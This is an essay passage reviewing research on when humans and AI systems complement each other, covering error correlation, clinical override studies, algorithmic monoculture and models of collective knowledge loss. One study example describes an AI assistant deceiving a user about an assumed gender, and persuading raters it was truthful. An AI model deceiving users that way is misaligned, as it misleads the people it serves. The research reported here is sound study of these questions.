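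Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, try to calculate how much correlation is too much. In their model, a person and an AI each give an answer and a level of confidence. Their theorem gives a threshold for error correlation, above which no rule that relies on those answers and confidence levels can beat the better of the two. For a person and an AI with the same accuracy, a, their formula for the threshold simplifies to

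a² / (1 − a)

The formula gives a threshold of 0.5 at 50% accuracy and 3.2 at 80%. A correlation can't be higher than 1, so it gives impossible values for any accuracy above about 62%.

According to a footnote, the formula is exact only for judges who do little better than chance, yet the paper still gives a threshold of 0.8 for judges who are 80% accurate. It also claims that nearly perfect judges would need almost no correlation, which contradicts a threshold that rises with accuracy. These numbers are too unreliable for a hospital to use in deciding whether its doctors can improve on an AI. There is better evidence for the general idea that combining judgments helps when their correlation is low enough. Across 4,000 pairings of people with image-recognition models, Guo and colleagues found an average gain of 4.2% for pairs below their threshold and almost none for pairs above it.

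### Choosing whom to believe

In practice, nobody knows in advance whether the human or the AI is right, so a hospital would need a rule for choosing between them. Shi and colleagues tested many such rules in 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Some rules used the human answer whenever the AI's confidence fell below a certain level, and others compared the AI's confidence with the people's. Even when the best rule for each combination was picked after the results were known, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the more accurate of the two, human or AI, on its own.

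Some rules did improve accuracy. The best rule for combining Sonnet with unassisted people scored 68.0% on the test questions, against 67.0% for Sonnet alone. Always choosing the better of the two answers would have scored 79.1%, so the rule gained about one of the twelve points available.

The rules did badly because confidence is a weak guide to who is right. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini scored 68%, and a similar measure based on agreement among the people on a panel scored 64%.

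An AI's confidence is least useful for deciding between its answer and people's when the AI is confidently wrong. Shi and colleagues asked each model every question five times and treated consistent answers as a sign of confidence. On 39 unsafe household tasks, people correctly said that the robot should refuse, but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so the confidence-based rule kept Sonnet's answer. One rule for Gemini selected the AI's answer on every question and so missed all 418 errors that people could have corrected.

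A rule based on the kinds of errors each side makes might do better. On one group of household tasks, following people whenever they refused an instruction that Sonnet accepted would have fixed 48 errors on unsafe instructions and created 15 on safe ones. But this rule is easy to find after seeing the answers, and it works much less well with Gemini, where it would have fixed 20 errors and created 14. A hospital that learned when to overrule one AI system might have to learn again after the next update.

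An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), had much the same difficulty when people were far less accurate than the AI. It compared people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions about science, facts, long documents and deception. The model scored 68.9% and people scored 49.9%. On 8.9% of the questions, people were right and the model was wrong, but combining their answers by confidence raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, to 69.3%.

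### When people see the AI's advice first

Hospitals usually show the AI's advice to a doctor, who then decides. They rarely use a separate rule to choose between the doctor's judgement and the AI's. The doctor might use the advice well, because the AI's reasons could help her see where it went wrong.

Shi and colleagues tried two forms of advice. In one, Sonnet gave up to three answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in its high-confidence answers and left the rest to the rater. Overall human accuracy hardly changed. It was 62.5% without advice, 61.7% with Sonnet's advice and 64.5% with Gemini's.

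Average accuracy changed less than accuracy on either the questions the AI got right or those it got wrong, because people with advice agreed more with the AI in both cases. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.7% without advice to 20.6% with Sonnet's advice. On questions that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's advice. On questions that the models got right, human accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's advice and 11.5 points with Gemini's. Sonnet's advice also reduced the share of all questions that people got right and Sonnet got wrong, from 12.7% to about 7%, so even a perfect method of choosing between the two answers would have improved much less on Sonnet alone.

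In one example, an AI assistant told a user that an eating disorder was "statistically less likely" in the user's demographic group, which assumed the user was male. It then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three people without advice correctly called the second message deceptive. Sonnet's advice included that reading but also an argument that the message was truthful, and two of the three people who saw the advice agreed with that argument.

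These comparisons don't prove that the advice caused the change. Shi and colleagues collected the answers in separate studies, and their records don't show that people were assigned to the conditions at random. The advice was also sometimes worse than the model's own answers. On two of the eight sets of questions, the models could search the web when they answered alone, but not when they advised people. On one of these sets, which tested looking up facts, people with Sonnet's advice scored 26.3 points lower than people without advice.

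Experiments suggest that specialists can rely too much on AI. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy was about 80% when the suggestions were right and between 20% and 45% when they were wrong. More experienced radiologists resisted the wrong suggestions better, but they were still much less accurate than when the suggestions were right. In a 2022 experiment, recruiters who had a better AI were less careful when reading CVs and performed worse than those who had a deliberately imperfect one.

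Doctors can also fail to take good advice. Margondai and colleagues report that on a test of diagnostic reasoning in 2024, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with GPT-4 could have gained up to 16 points by copying its answers.

### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

The best-known summary of this research is now mainly of historical interest. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare studies that used different scores, they measured effects in standard deviations:

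| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI's help, but when the AI alone was more accurate than the people, adding their input usually made the results less accurate. The results varied widely, and nearly all of the systems were much weaker than current AI.

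One experiment used the same design for different tasks. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone, the AI scored 73%, and people with the AI scored 69%. When they had to identify birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI again scored 73%, and people with the AI scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, shared roles would work less well once AI overtook people, because people would also become worse at knowing when to overrule it.

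But in more than 95% of the systems tested, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task, which is closer to what defenders of cognitive complementarity have in mind. Their average result was positive (+0.22) but far too uncertain to show a gain. Results were also better when people and AI created something, such as a text or an image, than when they chose from a fixed list of options.

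### Whether feedback helps

People are unlikely to learn when to trust an AI if they never find out whether they or the AI was right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results and found that most gave participants little chance to learn. A typical study had a single session with 30 cases, no practice and no feedback. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave participants the right answer after each case.

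Compared with the better of the human or AI alone, the average effect of combining them was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers, where the effect was +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. A plausible reason is that an AI can explain a wrong answer persuasively, and people need to see some of these explanations turn out to be wrong before they know which ones to distrust.

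Berger and colleagues call their evidence tentative. Only the −0.31 estimate clearly differs from zero. No study compared participants who got feedback with others who didn't, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, the reanalysis is a good reason not to treat the older average as a fixed fact about people. A doctor who works with the same system for years and sees the biopsy results might do much better than a volunteer who uses it for half an hour, provided that relying on it doesn't weaken her own skill.

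Feedback also becomes less informative as AI improves. A doctor who reviews 1,000 cases will see about 100 errors from an AI that is 90% accurate, but only about 10 from one that is 99% accurate. If those 10 errors are of different kinds, they may be too few to learn from.

### Seven clinical studies

The most useful recent evidence from medicine shows exactly which overrides helped. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last two columns count the times that clinicians kept their own diagnosis when the AI disagreed:

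| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Clinician right, AI wrong | Clinician wrong, AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Risk of gut bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Gut inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Severity of colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
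| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

In the first four studies the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and clinicians using it did worse than the AI alone. In the last three the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI, and working with it produced a complementarity gain. The largest gain, in the spinal study, is the least certain because that study used only 12 X-rays. In five of the studies, including the first four, researchers simulated the AI's advice, so its errors may not resemble those of a real system.

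Campagner and colleagues prove that when an AI is more accurate than clinicians, and clinicians keep every diagnosis on which they and the AI agree, the two together beat the AI alone only if clinicians override it correctly more often than incorrectly. They describe the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages clinicians from correcting it.

The counts suggest that the clinicians were too reluctant to accept the AI's corrections, whereas Shi and colleagues' raters seemed too ready to agree. In the knee study, clinicians switched from a right diagnosis to the AI's wrong one only 21 times, but kept a wrong diagnosis when the AI had the right one 238 times. The other three failures show the same pattern.

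Part of this difference may be due to whether people made their own judgement before or after seeing the AI's. The clinicians committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's answer, but the raters saw the advice first. Asking for a person's judgement first keeps it independent but may make the person defend it. The two groups also differed in expertise and did different tasks, so an experiment would have to vary the order to test whether it matters.

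Shi and colleagues suggest two other approaches that might keep people's judgement independent. One is to show people the evidence the AI found without its conclusion. In earlier work on fact-checking, people who received search results in this way relied on the AI more appropriately. The other is to have the AI produce tests that people can check even if they couldn't have found the answer alone. The second could work with a larger gap in ability between people and AI, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it.

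### An experiment that found a gain

People can improve on a slightly better AI. In Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, 69 participants in a classroom experiment played a game in which they ordered stock for a shop. They had to guess future demand, and some of their orders arrived late or never. A standard formula recommended how much to order, and a language model could adjust its recommendation. Each participant played three rounds, each with a different product and a different way of working:

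| Who decided | Average profit score |
|---|---|
| The formula alone | 0.376 |
| A person, with advice from the formula | 0.466 |
| The language model, with advice from the formula | 0.482 |
| The language model, with guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
| A person, with advice from the language model | 0.534 |

People with the language model's advice scored about 10% higher than the model alone or people without its advice, whichever did better. One reason was that they noticed when an order had been lost and ordered more. The formula treated lost orders as if they were still on their way, so it recommended buying too little, and the model sometimes made the same mistake.

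The comparison is slightly unusual because the people "alone" still had advice from the formula. Their score was also very close to the model's, so the experiment doesn't show what people could add to a much more accurate AI.

The average may also exaggerate how much people and the AI helped each other. Suppose half the players would score 40 alone, the other half 60, and the AI 50. If the weaker players copied the AI and the stronger ones ignored it, the average would be 55. That is higher than the 50 that the AI or the players would average alone, even though no player would have beaten the higher of their own solo score and the AI's.

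Baek and colleagues checked for this by estimating how much each player gained over whichever did better, the AI or that player alone. The average gain was 0.048 for one product, −0.012 for another and 0.022 for the third, and only the first clearly differed from zero. On this measure, the average gain across the three products is about 0.02, down from about 0.05.

They also estimate that at least 30% to 60% of players, depending on the product, beat both the AI and their own solo performance. That estimate depends on the largest gap between two groups of about 23 people, and chance alone would usually produce some gap. The 60% figure is convincing, but the 30% figure could be partly due to chance.

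The game did give people good conditions for learning, because they saw the actual demand after every order and could soon tell when the model had misread a trend. They used the same kind of knowledge as the model, such as when shoppers buy blazers, but did well because they didn't always miss the same things.

The gain appeared only when people reviewed every order. When they instead gave the model guidance every four periods, the result was no better than the model alone. A shop with a few products could have someone review each order, but a retailer with 100,000 products would have to choose which orders a person sees. To do that, it would need to know in advance where the AI was likely to be wrong.

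## Whether one AI source learns better than many

If people can correct only a few of a strong AI's errors, another AI might correct more of them. A health service therefore has to decide how many AI systems to use, as well as how to involve its staff. It could give every hospital the same system or let hospitals choose unrelated ones.

### What a single source gains

A single AI could learn from all the evidence at once if local evidence reached it, which Hayek doubted would happen. Suppose a complication normally affects 10 patients in 100,000, and a new drug raises this to 15. An AI that followed a million patients on the drug would find about 150 cases instead of the usual 100, far too many to attribute to chance. If ten systems each followed 100,000 patients, a typical one would find 15 cases instead of 10. Chance alone would produce 15 or more about one time in twelve, so that system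 would have little reason to suspect the drug.

Sharing a system also saves work. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) counts this as an advantage because users split the cost of building the system. If the AI misreads a certain kind of scan, one correction fixes the problem in every hospital that uses it. The AI also applies one standard, so patients with the same symptoms get the same diagnosis in different towns.

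But hospitals can pool their records without sharing an AI. Ten unrelated systems could all study the same million patients, and each would detect the complication. Any flaw in the records, such as missing follow-up data on patients who moved away, would also affect all ten. Pooling data therefore makes each system more accurate but makes their errors more alike.

### The effective number of sources

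Suppose n sources estimate the same quantity and a hospital takes the average. Each source's error has variance σ², and the errors of every pair have the same correlation, r. The variance of the average's error is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With independent sources it would be σ²/n. So n correlated sources are as good as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a paper on panels of AI judges, shows that this effective number can never exceed 1/r when r is positive, however many sources join:

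| Number of sources | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.43 | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 2.17 | 1.56 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 4.81 | 2.46 | 1.66 | 1.25 |
| Upper limit | 5 | 2.5 | 1.67 | 1.25 |

Shi and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.6 between two companies' models. At that correlation, averaging a hundred AI systems reduces error less than averaging two independent ones, because averaging removes the errors that differ between sources but leaves the errors they share.

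The formula assumes that all the sources are equally accurate. In practice, averaging a strong source with a weak one can make the answer worse. The formula also leaves out a second source's value as a check, since the hospital knows that at least one source is wrong when the two disagree.

### How alike different models are

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven companies. The task was to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and the most common answer among 100 people counted as right. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with an expected number of less than one if their errors had been independent.

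A majority vote of the nine scored 72.0%, and the best single model scored 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. These results favour relying on one source, as long as the hospital can tell which model is best.

The vote was still useful for identifying doubtful cases, which no single model's answers would have revealed. The majority was right 90.9% of the time when all nine models agreed but only about 63% of the time when they disagreed, so a hospital could have sent the disputed cases for further tests.

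By the same measure, people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the questions. But this comparison favours people, because the correct answer was defined as the one most people gave, so errors that most people shared were not counted.

Models from different companies can share specific mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote missed many correct answers that individual models had given.

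AI models may become less independent of one another as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies had built them. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this trend, since good models would all give the correct answer and all be marked wrong. But if the trend is real, the market could end up with more AI products and fewer independent sources.

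Asking the same model again is an even poorer substitute for a second opinion. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from the same model were worth between one and two independent ratings.

Some of the most striking figures are less reliable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, so all the models' errors on a question include the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common. The figures for people come from other research, which may have used different kinds of questions.

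Researchers disagree more about how similar models' open-ended answers are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give strikingly similar answers to requests such as "Write a metaphor involving time". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, replied that much of the similarity arises because the models are answering the same request. They found that some similarity remains after allowing for this, and that changing the prompt reliably makes the answers more varied, but they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

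There is also weak evidence that the best models have different strengths and that combining them would help. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), human evaluators compared ten models' answers to 62 questions against expert-approved answers. Claude came closest on 29 questions and Gemini on 31. The evidence is weak because two equally good models would also split the questions roughly evenly if chance decided each one.

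Most of these studies used models that are now outdated, and the exact correlations will change. But they all found that buying from several companies adds far less independence than one would expect from the number of companies.

### When every decision-maker uses the same algorithm

Correlated errors matter even when nobody combines the answers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that when organisations compete for the same people or things, each can gain by switching to the same more accurate algorithm, but they can end up worse off if they all do so.

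Here is an invented example. Two hospitals each want to hire a surgeon from a long list with one outstanding candidate. An algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time and second 10% of the time. Each hospital also has its own panel, which ranks her first 60% of the time. The two panels and the algorithm make independent errors and never choose the same wrong candidate. The hospitals hire in random order, and whichever goes second takes the best remaining name on its list. This table gives one hospital's chance of hiring her:

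| | The other hospital uses the algorithm | The other hospital uses its own panel |
|---|---|---|
| This hospital uses the algorithm | 40% | 49% |
| This hospital uses its own panel | 39% | 42% |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both hospitals adopt it, and each has a 40% chance. If both had kept their less accurate panels, each would have had a 42% chance. When the algorithm overlooks the candidate, both hospitals probably overlook her, whereas with separate panels, the second might notice her even if the first did not.

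The loss is often small. Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate a loss of about 4% in one case with three candidates. In one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm does no harm. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that, under fairly broad conditions, organisations that each choose their own best source of advice get at least half the total value they could get by coordinating their choices. This rules out a near-total loss under these conditions, but losing half would still be serious.

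Sharing an algorithm stops being harmful once it is good enough. If it ranked the surgeon first 90% of the time, the hospitals would hire her at least 90% of the time, compared with 84% using their own panels. The argument against sharing is therefore strongest while AI is only slightly better than the people it replaces. Two equally good algorithms with independent errors would do even better, but current models' errors are not that independent.

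A shared algorithm can also shut out the same people everywhere, which Bommasani and colleagues call outcome homogenisation. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of them may have been rightly rejected as unsuitable for the job, but someone whom the models misjudge can't solve the problem by applying to more firms.

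### An AI that learns from its own users

People read an AI's answers and repeat them in their own writing, which becomes training data for the next AI. The discussion so far has left out this effect of answers on later learning. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this loop with an aggregator, a system that pools many people's beliefs and feeds a combined answer back to them.

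The model works as follows:

1. Each person starts with one piece of evidence about an unknown quantity, equal to the true value plus a random error. Nobody receives any evidence after that.
2. In each round, people replace their belief with a weighted average of their own belief and their neighbours' beliefs.
3. The aggregator takes its own weighted average of everyone's beliefs. Its training weights determine how much each person counts.
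4. Its new answer is ρ times its old answer plus (1 − ρ) times this average. A low ρ therefore means fast updating.
5. People mix the aggregator's answer into their beliefs. The share they give it is their reliance on AI.

Everyone eventually reaches the same belief. The learning gap is the distance between that belief and the best estimate anyone could make from the original evidence, which is its plain average.

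Two doctors want to know how many days a drug takes off an illness. Evidence from the senior doctor's patients suggests 0 days and evidence from the junior doctor's patients suggests 1, so the best estimate is 0.5. The doctors update their beliefs in rounds. Each time, the senior doctor gives her own belief a weight of 0.8 and her colleague's 0.2, while the junior doctor gives the senior's belief 0.4 and his own 0.6. Without AI they settle on 0.333, which is 0.167 below the best estimate. This difference is the learning gap. It arises because the junior doctor gives the senior's belief twice the weight she gives his, so her evidence counts for two thirds of the result.

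Now add an AI that gives both doctors equal training weight, with a reliance of 0.3 and ρ = 0.5. Its first answer is the average of their original beliefs, 0.5. In the second round, the senior doctor's belief becomes

0.7 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.346

The rest follows in the same way:

| Round | Senior doctor | Junior doctor | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | No answer yet |
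| 1 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.346 | 0.458 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.393 | 0.424 | 0.426 |
| Final | 0.413 | 0.413 | 0.413 |

The final figure is easy to check, because from round 1 onwards the following sum stays at 0.413:

0.373 × senior + 0.252 × junior + 0.375 × AI

The AI therefore cuts the gap from 0.167 to 0.087. But if 80% of its training weight is on the senior doctor, the final belief is 0.269 and the gap grows to 0.231. The AI then repeats the opinion that both doctors already trusted too much, and the doctors take the repetition as further support.

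With these numbers, the junior doctor has a third of the influence without the AI, so the AI helps only if he gets more than a third of the training weight. About 68% would close the gap. An aggregator can correct a society's bias only if it gives neglected people more weight than the society does.

### How fast the AI should update

In the doctors' example, the effect of updating speed depends on the training weights:

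| Training weights | Very fast (ρ near 0) | ρ = 0.5 | Very slow (ρ near 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Gap of 0.107 | 0.087 | Near 0 |
| 80% on the senior doctor | 0.215 | 0.231 | Near 0.3 |

Slow updating preserves the AI's first answer, which was based on the original evidence, before the doctors influenced each other. This is helpful if the AI weighted the evidence well and harmful if it didn't.

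Acemoglu and colleagues consider a society with a majority and a minority, whose members talk mostly within their own group. The AI's designers know the size of the groups, but not how segregated they are or how much each relies on AI. They prove that when updating is slower than some threshold, there is a range of training weights that would reduce the learning gap in every plausible case, and that when updating is faster, there is no such range. They show that the threshold is at least ρ = 0.5.

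This is consistent with the doctors' example, where the AI helped at ρ = 0.5, because the designers there could have known whom each doctor trusted. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that in a fully known society, some training weights always help.

The test is so strict that an AI could improve learning in nearly all realistic societies and still fail. Each group's reliance on AI can be anything from almost none to almost total. If the majority is twice as large as the minority, the theorem assumes that people are always more than four times as likely to have links within their own group as outside it, and more than forty times as likely in the most segregated case. So the theorem shows that no training weights are safe everywhere under fast updating, but it doesn't show that a fast AI usually does harm.

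It is also unclear how fast real AI systems update by this measure, because ρ depends on how quickly people influence one another. If people revise their beliefs weekly and a company retrains its model twice a year, updating is slow. But a chatbot that searches the web before it answers can repeat opinions published that morning, some of which may come from its own earlier answers.

Training weights matter at any speed. With the same two-to-one majority and equal reliance on AI in both groups, an AI that gives the majority more than 80% of the weight always makes learning worse. Favouring the minority doesn't reliably correct this, because when reliance on AI is low, it helps only if segregation is moderate.

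### One global AI or several local ones

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single global AI aggregator with local ones. In this comparison there are two topics, and each group has evidence about only one of them. Each local AI trains only on the group that has evidence about its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other does. They prove that local AIs always improve learning on both topics compared with having no AI, and that replacing them with a global AI always makes learning worse on at least one topic.

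The following figures apply their model to a majority twice the size of the minority, where people are five times as likely to have links within their own group. ρ is 0.5, and the global AI weights the groups equally. Everyone's reliance on the global AI is 0.3. With local AIs, the informed group's reliance is 0.3 and the other group's is 0.1:

| | Gap on the majority's topic | Gap on the minority's topic | Sum |
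|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.24 | 0.76 | 1 |
| Global AI | 0.39 | 0.61 | 1 |
| Local AIs | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

The proof follows from the last column. A global AI with the same weights on both topics can only move error from one topic to the other, so its gaps always add up to 1. The local AIs' gaps always add up to less than 1, so the global AI must do worse than the local AIs on at least one topic.

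The result depends mostly on two assumptions. First, the global AI has to give each group the same weight on every topic, as if it trusted farmers and kidney specialists equally on kidney disease. A modern language model can learn to trust different people on different subjects, and one company could offer a set of local aggregators inside a single product. Second, people who know nothing about a topic start with a belief of 0, and the model averages that in as if it were evidence. They would distort the average much less if they could say they don't know.

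The result is therefore a good argument against treating all sources alike, but a weaker one against having a single AI. A health service with a single AI could address the objection by having it learn about rural care mainly from rural clinics.

### Why less communication can help

The aggregator model takes the evidence as given, but what people believe affects what evidence they collect. For example, doctors who have given up on a treatment stop learning about it. Zollman (2007) studied this problem with computer simulations in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. In some conditions, a simulated research community was more likely to reach the truth when its members knew less about one another's results.

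In a simplified, invented example, an old treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 55%, but nobody knows this yet. Ten hospitals each try the new treatment on ten patients and abandon it if it cures fewer than half. If they pool their results and judge by the total, there is about a 13% chance that fewer than 50 of the 100 patients recover and all ten hospitals abandon the better treatment. They then gather no more evidence about it that could correct the mistake.

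If each hospital sees only its own results, it has about a 26% chance of abandoning the treatment, so individual hospitals make more mistakes. But the chance that all ten abandon it is less than one in 500,000, so some will almost certainly continue, and the others can learn from them later.

Isolation harms some patients, who get the worse treatment in the meantime. Zollman found that more reliable communities are consistently slower to learn. Isolation helps mainly when the community is small and the options are hard to tell apart, and other philosophers of science have concluded that reducing communication is poor general advice.

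If a single AI gives every hospital the same recommendation, one unlucky run of results can end all testing of the new treatment, just as it can when the hospitals share all their results. But the AI could avoid this by asking two of the ten hospitals to continue with the new treatment. A central source can preserve variety on purpose, perhaps better than separate hospitals do by accident. The risk in Zollman's result arises when everyone acts on the current best guess, whether it comes from one AI or from ten that agree.

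### If the AI runs its own experiments

The model's aggregator only combines what people already believe. AI can already make discoveries, as the mathematical results of 2026 show, and including an AI that designed and ran clinical trials would change the model's conclusions.

Suppose the AI in the doctors' example also mixes the result of its own trials into its answer in every round. However small a share the trials get, everyone eventually believes the trials' result, regardless of the doctors' own evidence. The training weights affect only how long this takes. If the trials correctly estimate 0.5 days, the learning gap disappears even when 80% of the training weight is on the senior doctor. But if a flaw in the trials makes them show 0.2 days, the gap becomes 0.3, nearly twice what it was without AI.

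The case for slow updating is also weaker when new evidence keeps arriving. During an epidemic, an AI that kept its first answer would be repeating what doctors thought before they had seen many patients. It would do better to update quickly on new measurements while giving little weight to opinions that its own answers had shaped. To do that, it would need records of where each claim came from, which the aggregator in the model doesn't have.

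MIT's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a brief on the separate model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, accepts that new insights from AI would make a collapse less likely. But it concludes that public knowledge would still erode unless AI contributed a great deal.

An AI that runs experiments strengthens the case for one source in some ways, because it can avoid repeating failed trials and use the results of all earlier trials to choose the next one. But a central programme can repeat the same flaw in every trial. Medicine has no equivalent of a proof checker, so somebody has to repeat a trial to check the result. If the original trial counted patients as cured when they had merely stopped coming to the clinic, a second AI that analysed the same records would probably repeat the mistake, while a nurse who telephoned the patients would find it.

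## Whether people keep learning when AI supplies the answers

The nurse who telephones the patients finds the mistake because she knows enough medicine to doubt the trial's result. She learned that medicine partly by working through cases herself. A division of roles lasts only if people keep the knowledge their roles require, and they may stop acquiring it once an AI system answers their questions.

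In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu and colleagues show how a society could lose this knowledge even if everyone in it acts sensibly. Their aggregator model took people's evidence as given, but here they model how much effort people put into learning.

### How good advice can reduce shared knowledge

The model has two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is useful to everyone, such as how a disease works and which drugs treat it. Context-specific knowledge concerns one case, such as a patient's symptoms and other medicines. A good decision needs both, and in the main version of the model, knowing everything about a patient doesn't help a doctor who doesn't understand the disease.

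A doctor who works hard on a difficult case learns about both the patient and the disease. What she learns about the disease could also help other doctors, but she gets no reward for that, so she considers only her own patient when deciding how hard to work.

The model repeats these steps:

1. People inherit a stock of general knowledge and decide how much effort to put into learning.
2. An AI system gives each person information about their own case. The more accurate it is, the less their own effort adds.
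3. People make their decisions.
4. The community pools the small amount of general knowledge that each person's effort produced.
5. Some general knowledge goes out of date because the world changes.

The last two steps follow the equation

1/K(next) = 1/(K + E) + D

where K is the precision of general knowledge, E is what people's effort adds to it, and D is how much the world changes. K can never exceed 1/D, because even perfect knowledge of today is an imperfect guide to tomorrow.

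The AI's advice improves each decision when people first use it, but it causes harm later because people with good advice put less effort into learning. The next group then inherits less general knowledge, which makes learning about their own cases less useful, so they put in even less effort.

### When the decline feeds on itself

Whether this ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for extra effort falls by 1%. The critical value in the model is 4, at which a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by about a third.

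If the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge settles at a level above zero from any starting point except zero itself. More accurate AI lowers that level, but there is no tipping point.

If the elasticity is above 4, knowledge has a tipping point. It shrinks towards zero if it starts below that point and settles at a high level if it starts above it. As AI becomes more accurate, the tipping point rises and the high level falls until they meet. Beyond that accuracy, knowledge shrinks towards zero wherever it starts.

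The number 4 comes from comparing the effort needed to maintain knowledge with the effort people choose when little knowledge (K) is left. The effort needed shrinks in proportion to K², and the effort chosen shrinks in proportion to K raised to half the elasticity. When the elasticity is above 4, that exponent is greater than 2, so the effort chosen shrinks faster than the effort needed.

The critical elasticity depends on the model's assumptions. In one extension, people's public contributions can fall faster than their effort. This could happen if people still solved some problems themselves but stopped writing up the answers. If halving effort cuts public contributions to a quarter, the critical elasticity is only 2.

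### A toy model of the tipping point

The toy model below is invented and far simpler than the one in the paper. G is general knowledge and a is AI accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. In each generation, G moves to

G² / (G² + a²)

More inherited knowledge leads to more learning, and more accurate AI leads to less. Knowledge stays the same from one generation to the next if G is 0 or

G = (1 ± √(1 − 4a²)) / 2

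The smaller of these two values is the tipping point and the larger is the high level. The last column assumes that a good decision needs both general knowledge and the AI's advice, so its value is a × G:

| AI accuracy (a) | Tipping point | High level of knowledge | Value of decisions at the high level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.320 |
| 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.325 |
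| 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.307 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 0.6 | None | None | 0 after collapse |

At an accuracy of 0.3, a society that starts with knowledge of 0.12 reaches 0.83 in six generations, while one that starts with 0.08 falls below 0.01 in four.

Waiting too long to return to less accurate AI can make the loss of knowledge permanent. Suppose a society with knowledge of 0.9 adopts AI with an accuracy of 0.6. Its knowledge falls to 0.19 after six generations and 0.09 after seven. The society would recover if it went back to AI with an accuracy of 0.3 after six generations, but not after seven, because its knowledge would already be below the tipping point of 0.10.

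### Why more accurate AI can leave people worse off

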